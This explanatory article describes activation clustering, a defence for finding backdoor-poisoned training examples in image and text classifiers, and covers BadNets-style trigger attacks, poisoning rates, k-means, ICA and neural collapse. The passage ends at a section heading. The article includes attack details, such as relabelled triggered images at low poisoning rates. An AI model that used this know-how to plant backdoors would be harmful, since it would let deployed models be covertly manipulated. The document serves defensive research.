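# Activation clustering for separating poisoned from clean training examples

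## What problem does activation clustering solve?

Activation clustering is a method for finding training examples that an attacker has planted in a dataset to give a neural network a hidden behaviour. A neural network classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs or film reviews, into a fixed list of classes. It learns to do this from a training set, a large set of examples labelled with their classes. Organisations often gather these examples from crowd workers, customer records or public posts, and cannot check them one by one. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposed training a network on all the unchecked examples, then using the network's internal response to each example to pick out the planted ones.

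### A stop sign with a sticker

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated the attack in *BadNets*, a year before the defence was published. They used a network that classifies US traffic signs as stop signs, speed limits or warning signs. They took training photographs of stop signs, added a yellow square the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, labelled these pictures "speed limit" and put them in the training set. The trained network still classified ordinary stop signs about as well as before, but it classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed limits. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

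Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor. A poisoned example is a training example that an attacker has altered or inserted to change what the model learns. Here, the poisoned examples are the stop signs with a yellow square. The square is the trigger, the pattern that makes the backdoored model give the attacker's chosen answer. Speed limit is the target class, which is the label on the poisoned examples and the class the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered inputs. Stop sign is the source class, the true class of the poisoned examples.

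Gu and colleagues used mislabelled poison, which the attacker makes by taking examples from another class and relabelling them as the target class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) calls this "corrupted-label" poison, and *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls it "dirty-label". Clean-label poison carries a correct label because the attacker makes it from examples of the target class. In the traffic-sign case, it would consist of real speed-limit signs, altered but still labelled as speed limits.

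An attacker who can't control the labels has to use clean-label poison. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared database but antivirus software assigns the label. NIST adds that clean-label backdoors usually need more poisoned examples to work. Chen and colleagues tested activation clustering only on mislabelled poison, and it largely fails on clean-label poison.

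A person who looked at a stop sign labelled "speed limit" would see the mistake at once, so mislabelled poison is easy to spot, as Guo and colleagues point out. Finding it is still difficult because there are so many pictures to check.

### Why test accuracy does not reveal a backdoor

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on test examples held back from training. Those examples do not contain the trigger, which only the attacker knows, so they do not activate the backdoor. Gu and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 90.0% for a sign classifier trained without a backdoor, 89.3% for one backdoored with a yellow square as the trigger, and 90.2% for one backdoored with a picture of a flower.

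Some of the damage doesn't show up in average accuracy. When the trigger was a picture of a bomb, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, while the average over all three classes fell only to 87.1%. A developer who also had a model trained on clean data could have compared the two models class by class and become suspicious, but a developer with only the poisoned data can't make that comparison.

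*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures, with 5,000 in each of ten classes. The paper added a bright 3×3-pixel square to 1% of the training pictures and relabelled them as the target class. Test accuracy fell from 77.9% to 76.8%, which a developer could easily attribute to chance, while the share of pictures with the square that the network assigned to the target class rose from 3.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy sometimes falls much further. On a set of chest X-rays, with 10% of the training set poisoned, it fell from 86.6% to 75.6% on average and varied widely between runs.

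Poisoning is easier to notice when the attacker only wants to make a model worse at everything. NIST observes that this usually causes a sharp drop in ordinary performance measures.

### What the attacker and the defender can do

A threat model specifies what each side in an attack can do and what it knows. In Chen and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can manipulate some fraction of the training examples, including their labels. The attacker might be a dishonest data curator or crowd worker, or someone who has compromised one of the data sources. The attacker cannot interfere with the training process or the finished model.

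Let F be the network that clean data would have produced, F′ the network trained on the poisoned data, T(x) an input x with the trigger added, and t the target class. The attacker wants F′(T(x)) = t for inputs x from the source class, and F′(x) = F(x) for every input without the trigger. The second condition is an ideal, since two separately trained networks will disagree on some inputs. Guo and colleagues require only that the two networks have similar accuracy on clean test data.

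The defender trains the network, so it has the full training set and can read the network's activations at any layer. It does not know the trigger, the target class, or whether the data contains any poison. Tamang, who uses the same threat model, explicitly states that the defender does not know the amount of poison either.

Activation clustering cannot help against some real attacks, including the one in *BadNets*. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network, where the firm is the attacker and hands over only the finished model. The customer therefore has no training examples to sort. Guo and colleagues call this situation "full control" and note that a defender can search the training set for poison only when someone other than the attacker does the training. Activation clustering also cannot help against attackers who edit a released model's weights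 directly because, as Abbasi and colleagues remark, this may leave no trace in the training data.

### What was new in 2018

Chen and colleagues objected to what earlier defences against poisoning required. Two of these defences judged training examples by their effect on the classifier's performance. This meant retraining the classifier roughly as many times as there were examples, which is impractical for a deep network and a dataset of tens of thousands of images. These methods would also have missed backdoors, because the defender has no triggered inputs with which to measure the change in performance.

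Other defences needed trusted data, meaning examples verified as clean. One group of methods assumed that 10,000 to 60,000 trusted examples were available for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Another method removed neurons that stayed inactive on clean data, but it needed a trusted test set and reduced the model's accuracy. A third approach looked for outliers and was much less effective without a clean set for calibration.

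Chen and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs was the first method to detect backdoor poison and repair the model without trusted data. That claim is doubtful, because earlier the same month Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) had posted *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, which describes a method that also starts from an untrusted training set. The method scores each example by how far it lies from its class average along the direction in which the class varies most, removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model. The defender does have to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples.

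Activation clustering reduces retraining but doesn't eliminate it. Splitting the classes into groups takes one training run. But the test that Chen and colleagues judged best for deciding whether a group is poisoned requires training a new model without that group, which they concede can take a lot of computation. Even so, this adds only a few runs, far fewer than tens of thousands.

The code for activation clustering was released in IBM's open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. NIST still lists activation clustering as a way to clean training data, but cautions that such methods work better when a relatively large fraction of the data is poisoned.

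### The last hidden layer and its activations

Activation clustering works on numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its answer. The network's first layer takes in the input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a grey picture. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds the products and a learned constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The output layer turns the activations of the last hidden layer into one probability for each class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest probability.

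The digit classifier in *BadNets* takes in a picture as 28 × 28 = 784 brightness values. After several layers, the last hidden layer produces 512 activations, which the output layer uses to compute ten probabilities, one per digit. Any information the network uses to choose between a 3 and an 8 must therefore be present in those 512 activations.

Two pictures can get the same answer and still have quite different activations, because many different lists of 512 numbers lead to the same digit. Activation clustering records the last hidden layer's activations for every training example, then divides each class into two groups of examples with similar activations. This is meant to put the poisoned examples in a group of their own, since they reach the target class for a different reason from the clean ones.

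### Two ways to count the poison

Because activation clustering treats each class separately, "10% poisoned" can mislead. It could mean 10% of the whole training set (the dataset poisoning rate) or 10% of the examples labelled with the target class (the within-class poison share). Tran and colleagues planted a backdoor in a network trained on CIFAR-10 using 250 poisoned pictures, which were 0.5% of the training set and about 5% of the target class. This made the network misclassify around 90% of test pictures containing the trigger.

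When the poison is mislabelled, the poisoned share of the target class is p / (q + p), where p is the dataset poisoning rate and q is the share of the dataset that belonged to the target class before the attack. The denominator includes p because the relabelled examples enlarge the class they join. On CIFAR-10, where q is 10%, a dataset rate of 1% gives a poisoned share of 9%, a rate of 5% gives 33%, and a rate of 10% gives 50%. In Tamang's chest X-ray data, the target class started with about a quarter of the images, and a dataset rate of 10% came to 28% of the class.

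Clean-label poison does not enlarge the class, since the altered examples were already in it, so the within-class share is p / q. This share equals the dataset-wide poisoning rate when an attacker poisons every class equally. Chen and colleagues did this in their main digit experiment, where each digit was the target class for pictures of the digit before it.

### Measuring detection

A detector can be wrong about an example in two ways, by flagging a clean one or by missing a poisoned one. Suppose a class has 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and a detector flags 120.

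| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The usual measures all come from these counts:

- The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that the detector flags by mistake: 40 of 900, or 4.4%.
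- Precision is the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned: 80 of 120, or 67%.
- Accuracy is the share of all examples that the detector judges correctly: 940 of 1,000, or 94%. This is the detector's accuracy, a different thing from the classifier's test accuracy.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 0.73.

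Accuracy overstates how well a detector works when few examples are poisoned. If 10% of a class is poisoned, a detector that flags nothing is 90% accurate. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) reports that activation clustering had high accuracy but poor F1 in many settings, because most of the data was clean. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) uses F1 because a detector should do well on both precision and recall, and F1 is low if either one is.

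Some of the measures can be undefined on clean data. The true-positive rate is undefined because there are no poisoned examples to detect, and Tamang notes that precision is also undefined if the detector flags nothing. The false-positive rate is always defined, and it is the figure to look for when someone runs a detector on clean data.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class, so it measures the classifier rather than the detector. Guo and colleagues exclude test inputs that already belong to the target class, since classifying a speed-limit sign with a sticker as a speed limit is correct and isn't evidence of a backdoor. A high rate before any defence confirms that the model has a backdoor. Measuring the rate again after the defender has removed the flagged examples and retrained shows whether the backdoor is gone, which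 the true-positive rate alone cannot show. For example, a detector that finds 80% of the poison in a CIFAR-10 training set with a 5% poisoning rate removes 2,000 poisoned images and leaves 500, or about 1% of the set. At a 1% poisoning rate, Tamang's attack still succeeded 91.7% of the time.

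## How does the method split each class into two groups?

Chen and colleagues set out activation clustering as a short piece of pseudocode, Algorithm 1. It has six steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data, including any poison.
2. Pass every training example through the trained network and record the activations of the last hidden layer as one list of numbers.
3. Group these lists by class.
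4. Within each class, reduce each list to a few numbers. Chen and colleagues used ten.
5. Run two-cluster k-means, an algorithm that divides a set of points into two clusters, on each class.
6. Examine the two clusters for signs of poison.

Step 6 needs tests of its own, because k-means returns two clusters for every class, with or without poison.

In Step 1, the defender lets the network learn the backdoor, because a network that had never seen the trigger would have no backdoor for its activations to reveal. The defender does not deploy the network in that state. Step 2 takes few resources by comparison. For 60,000 pictures with 512 activations each, it produces about 31 million numbers, which take up roughly 120 megabytes.

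### Which activations, and which class

Chen and colleagues used only the activations of the last hidden layer. On MNIST, they found detection was better with this layer alone, though they give no figures for the difference. They reason that early layers respond to low-level image features, which are less likely to reveal poison and may only add noise. Recording every layer can also produce hundreds of thousands of numbers per example, which makes clustering harder.

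Chen and colleagues describe step 3 in two different ways in the version of the paper published in workshop proceedings. They group examples by the class the trained network predicts in the pseudocode, but by label in the text.

Grouping by label and grouping by predicted class give the same groups if the network classifies every training example as its label says, and many networks come close to that. The groups differ when the network has not fitted its training data well. For example, the trained network may still classify a stop sign with a yellow square as a stop sign, even though its label is "speed limit". Grouping by predicted class then puts it among ordinary stop signs, which it resembles, so k-means has little chance of separating it. It is more likely to stand out among the speed limit signs, where grouping by label would put it.

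Misclassified clean examples can also interfere with the split. If the network classifies 90% of the training examples correctly, grouping by predicted class puts about 10% of them in a class other than their own. In a class where 10% of the examples are poisoned, that is about as many misclassified examples as poisoned ones, and they could end up in the smaller cluster alongside the poison or instead of it.

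Grouping by label is therefore safer, and IBM's released code does it this way. The pseudocode has a small error elsewhere, numbering the classes from 1 to n but looping from 0 to n, so the mismatch may also be an error.

### Two-cluster k-means

Steps 4 and 5 are easier to follow in reverse, because the only purpose of step 4 is to help k-means work.

K-means treats each example as a point whose coordinates are its list of numbers. It looks for the split into clusters C₁ and C₂, with means μ₁ and μ₂, that makes this sum as small as possible:

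W = Σ (x in C₁) ‖x − μ₁‖² + Σ (x in C₂) ‖x − μ₂‖²

The term ‖x − μ‖² is the squared distance between a point x and a mean μ, which is the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. W is small when every point lies close to the mean of its own cluster.

A computer can't try every split, since a class of 5,000 examples has about 2⁴⁹⁹⁹ of them. EPFL's *k-means*, a page of course notes from the Swiss university, gives the standard shortcut. Place two centres, then repeat two steps until nothing changes:

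- Assign each point to the nearest centre.
- Move each centre to the mean of the points assigned to it.

Neither step can increase W, because moving a point to a nearer centre shortens its distance, and the mean of a group is the location that minimises the total squared distance to the group's members. The procedure therefore always stops.

Suppose a class has six examples, each described by a single number. The clean examples are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the poisoned examples are at 9 and 10. The two cluster centres start at 0 and 3.

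| Round | Centres | Nearest the lower centre | Nearest the upper centre | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 3 | 0, 1 | 2, 3, 9, 10 | 87 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 9, 10 | 34 |
| 3 | 1.5 and 9.5 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 9, 10 | 5.5 |

In round 1, two clean points, 2 and 3, share a cluster with the poisoned points. The poisoned points are far enough away to raise this cluster's mean to 6, so 2 and 3 are closer to the other cluster's mean, 0.5, and move to that cluster in round 2. No point moves in round 3, so the algorithm stops with the clean points in one cluster and the poisoned points in the other.

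Without the poisoned points, the algorithm would split the clean examples into {0, 1} and {2, 3} from the same start. It splits every class in two, even one that should stay whole.

The starting centres don't affect the final split in this example, because no other split is stable, but in general they can. According to the EPFL notes, k-means converges to a local minimum, a split that neither step can improve, even if a quite different split would have a lower W.

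For example, suppose the clean examples are at (0, 0) and (0, 1) and the poisoned examples are at (4, 0) and (4, 1). The correct split has W = 1. If the centres start on the two clean examples, each cluster gets one clean example and the poisoned example directly across from it. The centres then move to (2, 0) and (2, 1), and the algorithm stops there with W = 16.

The Python library scikit-learn reduces this risk by default with a method called k-means++, which picks starting centres at random but favours points far from the centres already chosen. If the first centre in the rectangle is (0, 0), basic k-means++ has only a 1 in 34 chance of picking (0, 1) as the second. Scikit-learn lowers the risk further by trying several candidates for each centre and keeping the best.

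Chen and colleagues tried three other clustering methods and found k-means the most effective in speed and accuracy, but they print no figures for the comparison. The other methods make different assumptions about what a cluster is:

- DBSCAN looks for regions where points lie close together and leaves isolated points out of every cluster. It doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, but the user has to specify how close counts as close.
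- Gaussian mixture models fit a set of bell-shaped clouds to the points, and each cloud can have its own size and shape.
- Affinity propagation picks out representative examples and attaches every other example to one of them. It also finds the number of clusters for itself.

Affinity propagation is slower than k-means because it compares every example with every other. For an MNIST class with about 6,000 clean examples, that is about 36 million comparisons, while two-cluster k-means computes about 12,000 distances in each round.

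The difference in accuracy is harder to judge without figures, and the result may not hold for other data or settings. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* describes CCA-UD, a later defence that returns to density-based clustering, the family that includes DBSCAN. CCA-UD can therefore find more than two clusters in a class, or none, and it then tests the clusters for poison differently.

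### Why reduce the activations first?

Chen and colleagues reduced the dimensionality of the activations before running k-means, because k-means relies entirely on distances, and distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows.

If each activation varies independently across clean examples, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two clean examples averages 20 in a layer with 10 activations and 1,024 in a layer with 512. Its standard deviation across pairs is about 9 in the small layer and 64 in the large one.

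If poisoned examples differ from clean ones by 5 in a single activation, this adds 25 to the squared distance between a clean example and a poisoned one. With 10 activations, 25 is nearly three standard deviations of that distance and easy to notice. With 512, it is less than half a standard deviation, so chance differences in the other 511 activations hide it.

Activations in a real network are correlated, so the problem is usually milder than in this example. Correlation also lets us shorten the list without losing much, because if many activations rise and fall together, a few numbers can describe most of the differences between examples.

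Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces each example's 512 activations to ten numbers. It finds the direction in which the activations vary most across examples, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. The first ten directions give the ten numbers, each a weighted sum of the original activations.

Independent component analysis (ICA) breaks data into components that are as statistically independent as possible. Its classic use is to separate mixed signals, for example to recover two voices from two microphones that each picked up both. scikit-learn's *Decomposing signals in components (matrix factorization problems)* notes that ICA is not typically used to reduce dimensions, but Chen and colleagues found it more effective than PCA for activation clustering.

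Algorithm 1 applies the reduction to each class separately. Across the whole dataset, the directions along which activations vary most probably distinguish one class from another, such as a 3 from an 8. Within a single class, the leading directions describe how examples with that label differ, which can include the difference between clean and poisoned examples.

### Why did independent components work better?

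Chen and colleagues do not explain why ICA works better than PCA. The way the standard ICA algorithm works suggests that the benefit should come from rescaling the data rather than from the independence of the components.

K-means uses only the distances between points and means. Rotating all the points together leaves these distances unchanged, so it cannot change which split has the lowest W. Two methods that give the same points apart from a rotation are therefore equally good for k-means.

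scikit-learn's *FastICA* documentation shows that the common algorithm for ICA has two stages. The first, called whitening, projects the data onto the first principal components, just as PCA does, and rescales them. After this stage, the directions are uncorrelated and all have the same variance. The second stage multiplies the result by an "unmixing matrix" to get the independent components. With the current default setting, these also have equal variance, and independent components are uncorrelated by definition. The only linear operations that keep directions uncorrelated and equal in variance are rotations and reflections, and both preserve distances.

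ICA with ten components is therefore PCA with ten components followed by a rescaling and a rotation, and only the rescaling can change the k-means clusters. Scikit-learn's PCA centres the data but does not rescale it by default. Its guide recommends turning on this rescaling, called whitening, when a later step such as k-means assumes that the data varies equally in all directions.

Rescaling can change the result because k-means sums squared distances, so a direction with a large variance dominates. Suppose the pictures in a class differ in stroke thickness, which follows a bell curve with a variance of 100. Suppose also that 20% of the class is poisoned, and that in a separate direction every clean example is at 0 and every poisoned example is at 5. The variance in that direction is 0.2 × 0.8 × 5² = 4.

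Cutting a bell curve in half removes about 64% of its variance. Splitting the class into thick and thin strokes therefore lowers W by 64 per example, while separating the poison lowers it by only 4, so the best split is by thickness. After rescaling, both directions have a variance of 1. Splitting by thickness now lowers W by 0.64 per example, while separating the poison lowers it by 1, so the best split separates the poison.

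Rescaling does not always help, because it also magnifies directions in which the examples barely differ. Noise in the tenth component then counts as much as real variation in the first.

This explanation may not apply to the 2018 experiments, because Chen and colleagues don't name the software they used for ICA. Scikit-learn's *fastica function* documentation also shows that the default whitening changed from "arbitrary" to unit variance in version 1.3. The explanation still holds if the arbitrary variance is the same in every direction, as it is in the standard whitening step, because multiplying all distances by one number doesn't change which centre is nearest. A defender can check the explanation by running k-means on whitened PCA and on ICA with the same number of components. The two should give the same clusters, apart from differences due to the starting centres.

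Chen and colleagues tried six, ten and fourteen independent components, got roughly equal results and used ten in their experiments. Since whitening keeps only the leading principal components, the difference between clean and poisoned examples must have been largely visible in the first six. If poison produced a weaker difference, that difference could fall outside the components the defender keeps, and k-means would then fail to separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

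### How software libraries implement the split

Researchers often run activation clustering from existing libraries, not all of which follow the paper. IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* announced IBM's own version and sample code for testing the defence on an image classifier. The toolbox's *art.defences.detector.poison* documents the current settings.

Two research libraries also include the method. TrojanZoo, a collection of backdoor attacks and defences, has a version in its image package, trojanvision, documented in *training_filtering*. BackdoorBench, which runs many attacks against many defences under common conditions, describes its version in *defense.ac*.

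| | Reduction method | Dimensions | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | ICA | 10 | 2 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | PCA, FastICA or t-SNE | Set by the user | Set by the user |
| trojanvision | FastICA by default, PCA optional | 10 by default | 2 by default |
| BackdoorBench | PCA | Set by the user | 2 by default |

The default settings in trojanvision are the closest to the paper. The package uses ordinary k-means when the defender clusters the full training set, and mini-batch k-means for a smaller number of examples. Mini-batch k-means updates the centres from small random batches, which makes it faster but slightly less exact.

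The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox clusters only with k-means, but it lets users choose the reduction method, the number of dimensions and the number of clusters. Its documentation does not state the defaults for these settings, so anyone reproducing the 2018 method should set FastICA, ten dimensions and two clusters explicitly. Using t-SNE departs further from the paper. Researchers mostly use t-SNE to plot high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions. It keeps neighbouring points together but distorts the distances between groups, which k-means depends on. Asking for more than two clusters also changes the method, since several clusters may then contain clean examples.

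Unlike the paper, BackdoorBench uses PCA, which Chen and colleagues found less effective, and its documentation mentions no rescaling. Its results may therefore understate how well the original method works, particularly when harmless variation within a class is much larger than the difference between clean and poisoned examples. All three libraries also let users choose the rule for flagging a cluster as poisoned, so a published result for "activation clustering" can depend on the library's settings as well as on the attack.

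## Why would poisoned examples form their own cluster?

Two-cluster k-means can find the poison only if poisoned and clean examples have different activations. Chen and colleagues expect them to differ because the network assigns both the same label based on different features. It labels an ordinary speed-limit sign as a speed limit because it detects speed-limit features, but it gives a stop sign with a yellow square the same label because it detects stop-sign features together with the square. The last hidden layer's activations should show that difference.

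Chen and colleagues also expect this difference to be larger than the ordinary differences within a class. A backdoored network must still tell clean stop signs from clean speed-limit signs, so the two classes need different activations. A stop sign with a small square on it looks much like any other stop sign, so its activations should resemble those of stop signs and differ from those of speed-limit signs. Training does not require the network to tell a 25 mph sign from a 35 mph sign when both carry the label "speed limit", so that kind of variation should affect the activations less.

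### Why the argument is not a proof

Suppose the last hidden layer has only three neurons. The first responds to speed-limit features, the second to stop-sign features and the third to the yellow square. The output layer computes the speed-limit score as the first activation plus twice the third, and the stop score as the second activation.

| Input | Activations | Speed-limit score | Stop score | Answer |
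|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-limit sign | (10, 0, 0) | 10 | 0 | Speed limit |
| Stop sign | (0, 10, 0) | 0 | 10 | Stop |
| Stop sign with square | (0, 10, 10) | 20 | 10 | Speed limit |

The stop sign with the square gets the answer "speed limit", but its activations are 17.3 away from those of the speed-limit sign and only 10 away from those of the ordinary stop sign. K-means would easily separate it from the real speed-limit signs.

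A different network could give the same three answers without separating poisoned signs from speed-limit signs. Its earlier layers might detect the square, switch off the stop-sign neuron and switch on the speed-limit neuron. The poisoned sign would then have the activations (10, 0, 0), the same as a speed-limit sign. Both networks fit the training labels equally well, so only experiments can show which kind training tends to produce.

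In their 2018 experiments, Chen and colleagues plotted the activations of three poisoned classes (the digit 6, speed-limit signs and negative film reviews) along their first three principal components. Each class split into two visible groups. The positive reviews, which contained no poison, did not.

### Are the two groups already visible in the pixels?

Since mislabelled poison comes from a different class, k-means might be able to separate it using the raw images, without a network. Chen and colleagues tested this on MNIST by reducing each image's pixel values to ten components and splitting the images into two clusters, using the same methods as for the activations.

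With 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the pixels gave an average accuracy of 58.6%, below the 90% from flagging nothing, and an F1 score of 15.8%. Clustering the activations gave nearly 100% on both measures.

The pixel results varied widely between digits. The F1 score was 48.6% for the class labelled 0, where the poisoned examples were 9s, but only 0.07% for the class labelled 1, where they were 0s. A person can easily tell a 0 from a 1, so k-means must have split that class by some other feature, perhaps the slant of the strokes.

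Clustering the pixels worked much better when the attacker poisoned 33% of each class, with 90.8% accuracy and an F1 score of 86.4%, so at that level the images already contain much of the separation. One likely reason for the improvement is that more poison adds more variance. If a share p of a class is poisoned and the clean and poisoned averages are a distance d apart, the gap contributes p(1 − p)d² to the variance of the class. That is 0.09d² at 10% and 0.22d² at 33%, so the ten components are more likely to capture the gap at 33%.

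The comparison shows that training makes the poison easier to separate, but not that the backdoor is responsible. A network trained only on clean digits also learns to tell 9s from 0s, so it might separate 9s labelled "0" from real 0s without a backdoor. Chen and colleagues do not report testing this.

### Classes with natural subgroups

K-means splits each class into only two clusters, and some classes already contain several kinds of clean example. The split could then separate two of those kinds and leave the poison mixed in with one of them. Similarly, if the poison comes from several source classes, k-means could separate one kind of poison from another.

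Chen and colleagues tested both possibilities. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class, "7+", and used it as a target class and as a source of poison. They also poisoned the warning signs in LISA, a US traffic-sign dataset, with stop signs and speed-limit signs. The warning class is already varied, and includes signs for pedestrian crossings, merging lanes, road dips and traffic lights.

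| Target class | Where the poison came from | F1 score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7+ | 6 | 99.78% | 99.93% |
| 7+ | 4, 5 and 6 | 99.68% | 99.9% |
| 0 | 7+ | 99.95% | 99.98% |
| 0 | 7, 8 and 9 | 99.9% | 99.97% |
| Warning signs | Stop signs and speed-limit signs | 100% | 100% |

K-means separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly every time. To see why, Chen and colleagues plotted the 7+ class with its poisoned 4s, 5s and 6s, and added clean 4s, 5s and 6s for comparison. The poisoned examples lay together, close to the clean examples of their source classes. The 7s, 8s and 9s were much less separated, which Chen and colleagues attribute to their shared label.

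This plot fits the argument well, but it shows only three principal components from one experiment, with no measured distances. The experiments also used a lot of poison, which made up 15% of the 7+ class when the source classes were 4, 5 and 6, and 30% of the warning signs, a share chosen to help the network learn both backdoors.

### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on three premises:

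- The poison comes from another class. Otherwise it has no source-class features to set it apart, which is why clean-label poison causes so much trouble.
- The network has learned the backdoor, so that the trigger gives the poisoned examples a shared reason for their answer.
- The last hidden layer keeps features of the source class, even though the network no longer needs them once it has settled on the target class.

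The second premise can fail when there is too little poison. On LISA, Chen and colleagues could not insert a backdoor when they poisoned 10% or less of the target class. A network may still fit a few mislabelled pictures by memorising each one. These pictures would share source-class features but have no common trigger signal to group them.

### What happens late in training?

A finding made two years after activation clustering challenges the third premise. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three types of image classifier on seven datasets and continued training after the networks classified essentially every training example correctly. The activations of each class shrank towards the class average, an effect they called neural collapse.

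Poisoned examples carry the target label, so complete collapse would give them the same activations as clean examples of the target class. If a fraction p of the class is poisoned, and the average activations of its clean and poisoned examples are a distance d apart, the variance of the class is at least p(1 − p)d². The variance can therefore reach zero only if d does too, in which case k-means would have nothing to separate.

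In practice, training stops before that point. The poison then becomes harder to find only if the gap between the poisoned and clean groups shrinks faster than the spread within each group.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, found that differences between subgroups of a class can survive training. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on the five labels. The activations collapsed into five clusters, as expected, but each contained two smaller clusters that matched the original classes and remained after 1,000 passes through the training data.

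They then recovered the original classes with a procedure much like activation clustering, reducing the activations to two dimensions with t-SNE and using k-means to split each merged class in two. A simple classifier trained on the recovered labels reached over 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, about as good as a ResNet-18 trained on the real labels. This supports the premise that the last layer keeps source-class features. However, the two halves of each merged class were equal in size, whereas poisoned examples are usually a small minority.

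Yang and colleagues found that the subgroups survived in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG. When they merged similar classes, some became hard to tell apart, such as bicycles and motorcycles, or crabs and lobsters. Poison from a class that resembles the target class may therefore be harder to separate. The VGG result is less worrying because Chen and colleagues used a variant of VGG on LISA and still separated the poison perfectly.

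The same experiments weaken the claim that natural variation within a class has little effect on activations. The network distinguished airplanes from dogs even though no label required it to. If an attacker poisoned 10% of that merged class, k-means might separate airplanes from dogs instead of clean from poisoned examples. Chen and colleagues did not have this problem when they merged digits, but digits are simple images and the result may not extend to photographs.

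### Does poison stay separate in the last layer?

Studies of backdoored networks differ on where the poisoned examples end up. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, argues that neural collapse pulls mislabelled poison towards the average of the target class. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned, and in his plot of its last-layer activations, images with the trigger from all nine other classes landed in one compact region near the target class. But in Chen and colleagues' plot, the poison lay near its source classes. K-means could still find a compact group beside the target class, but Granziol does not measure how far the poison is from the target class.

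Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, found that poisoned data can interfere with neural collapse. They measured the spread within classes relative to the spread between class averages, which falls to zero under complete collapse. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, this ratio was 0.16 for a clean network and 1.35, 2.25 and 5.06 for networks with 5%, 10% and 20% of the data poisoned. On CIFAR-10 they found no significant difference. They describe the collapse on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, as weaker under poisoning, but their figures are almost equal, at 0.89 for the clean network and 0.88 with 5% poison.

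The large spread on GTSRB does not show that poisoned and clean examples form two groups. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li, 2023) used the same dataset with a different network and found little separation in the last layer before the classifier. At each layer, it compared every input's activations with the average for clean examples of the target class. The difference between clean and poisoned inputs grew until a late layer, then shrank as the trigger took effect.

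When Jebreel and colleagues ran activation clustering on GTSRB, it caught only 0.30% of the inputs whose trigger was a small square. On CIFAR-10, it caught 99.52% but also flagged 31% of the clean inputs. They used the method, with a small clean dataset, to screen new inputs to a trained model, so these figures do not directly measure how well it separates poisoned from clean training data. But they suggest that the difference between poisoned and clean examples can disappear in the last layer.

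A similar problem appeared in *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024), which relabelled poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures from each class as the next class, as Chen and colleagues had done with digits. With 10% of the data poisoned, the poisoned pictures separated from the clean ones in early and middle layers but less so in deeper ones. However, the plots combine all ten classes, which may hide a separation within each class.

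For poisoned examples to form their own cluster, the network must train long enough to learn the backdoor, but further training strengthens the collapse that can erase source-class features. According to *MahaVar* (2026), a paper on recognising unfamiliar inputs, complete collapse requires long training after the training error reaches zero, but signs of it appear earlier. Yang and colleagues found that the natural groups in the data emerged before the grouping by label.

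A model may represent poisoned examples differently if it memorises them instead of learning a backdoor. *Memorization-Dilation* (Nguyen, Levie and Lienen, 2022) cites evidence that memorising noisy examples weakens neural collapse. If memorising poisoned examples has the same effect, the target class would stay more spread out, but not necessarily in two separate groups.

A defender cannot know in advance at which stage of training the poisoned examples will separate best from the clean ones. The defender could save the network at several stages, cluster the activations from each, and compare the results without extra training runs.

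## How do cluster size and silhouette score decide which cluster is poisoned?

Because k-means splits every class in two, the defender needs a second test to decide whether either cluster contains poison. Chen and colleagues proposed comparing the sizes of the two clusters, using a silhouette score to measure how well separated they are, or retraining the network without a suspect cluster. The first two methods require much less computation than retraining because they use only the clusters k-means already produced.

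### The relative size rule

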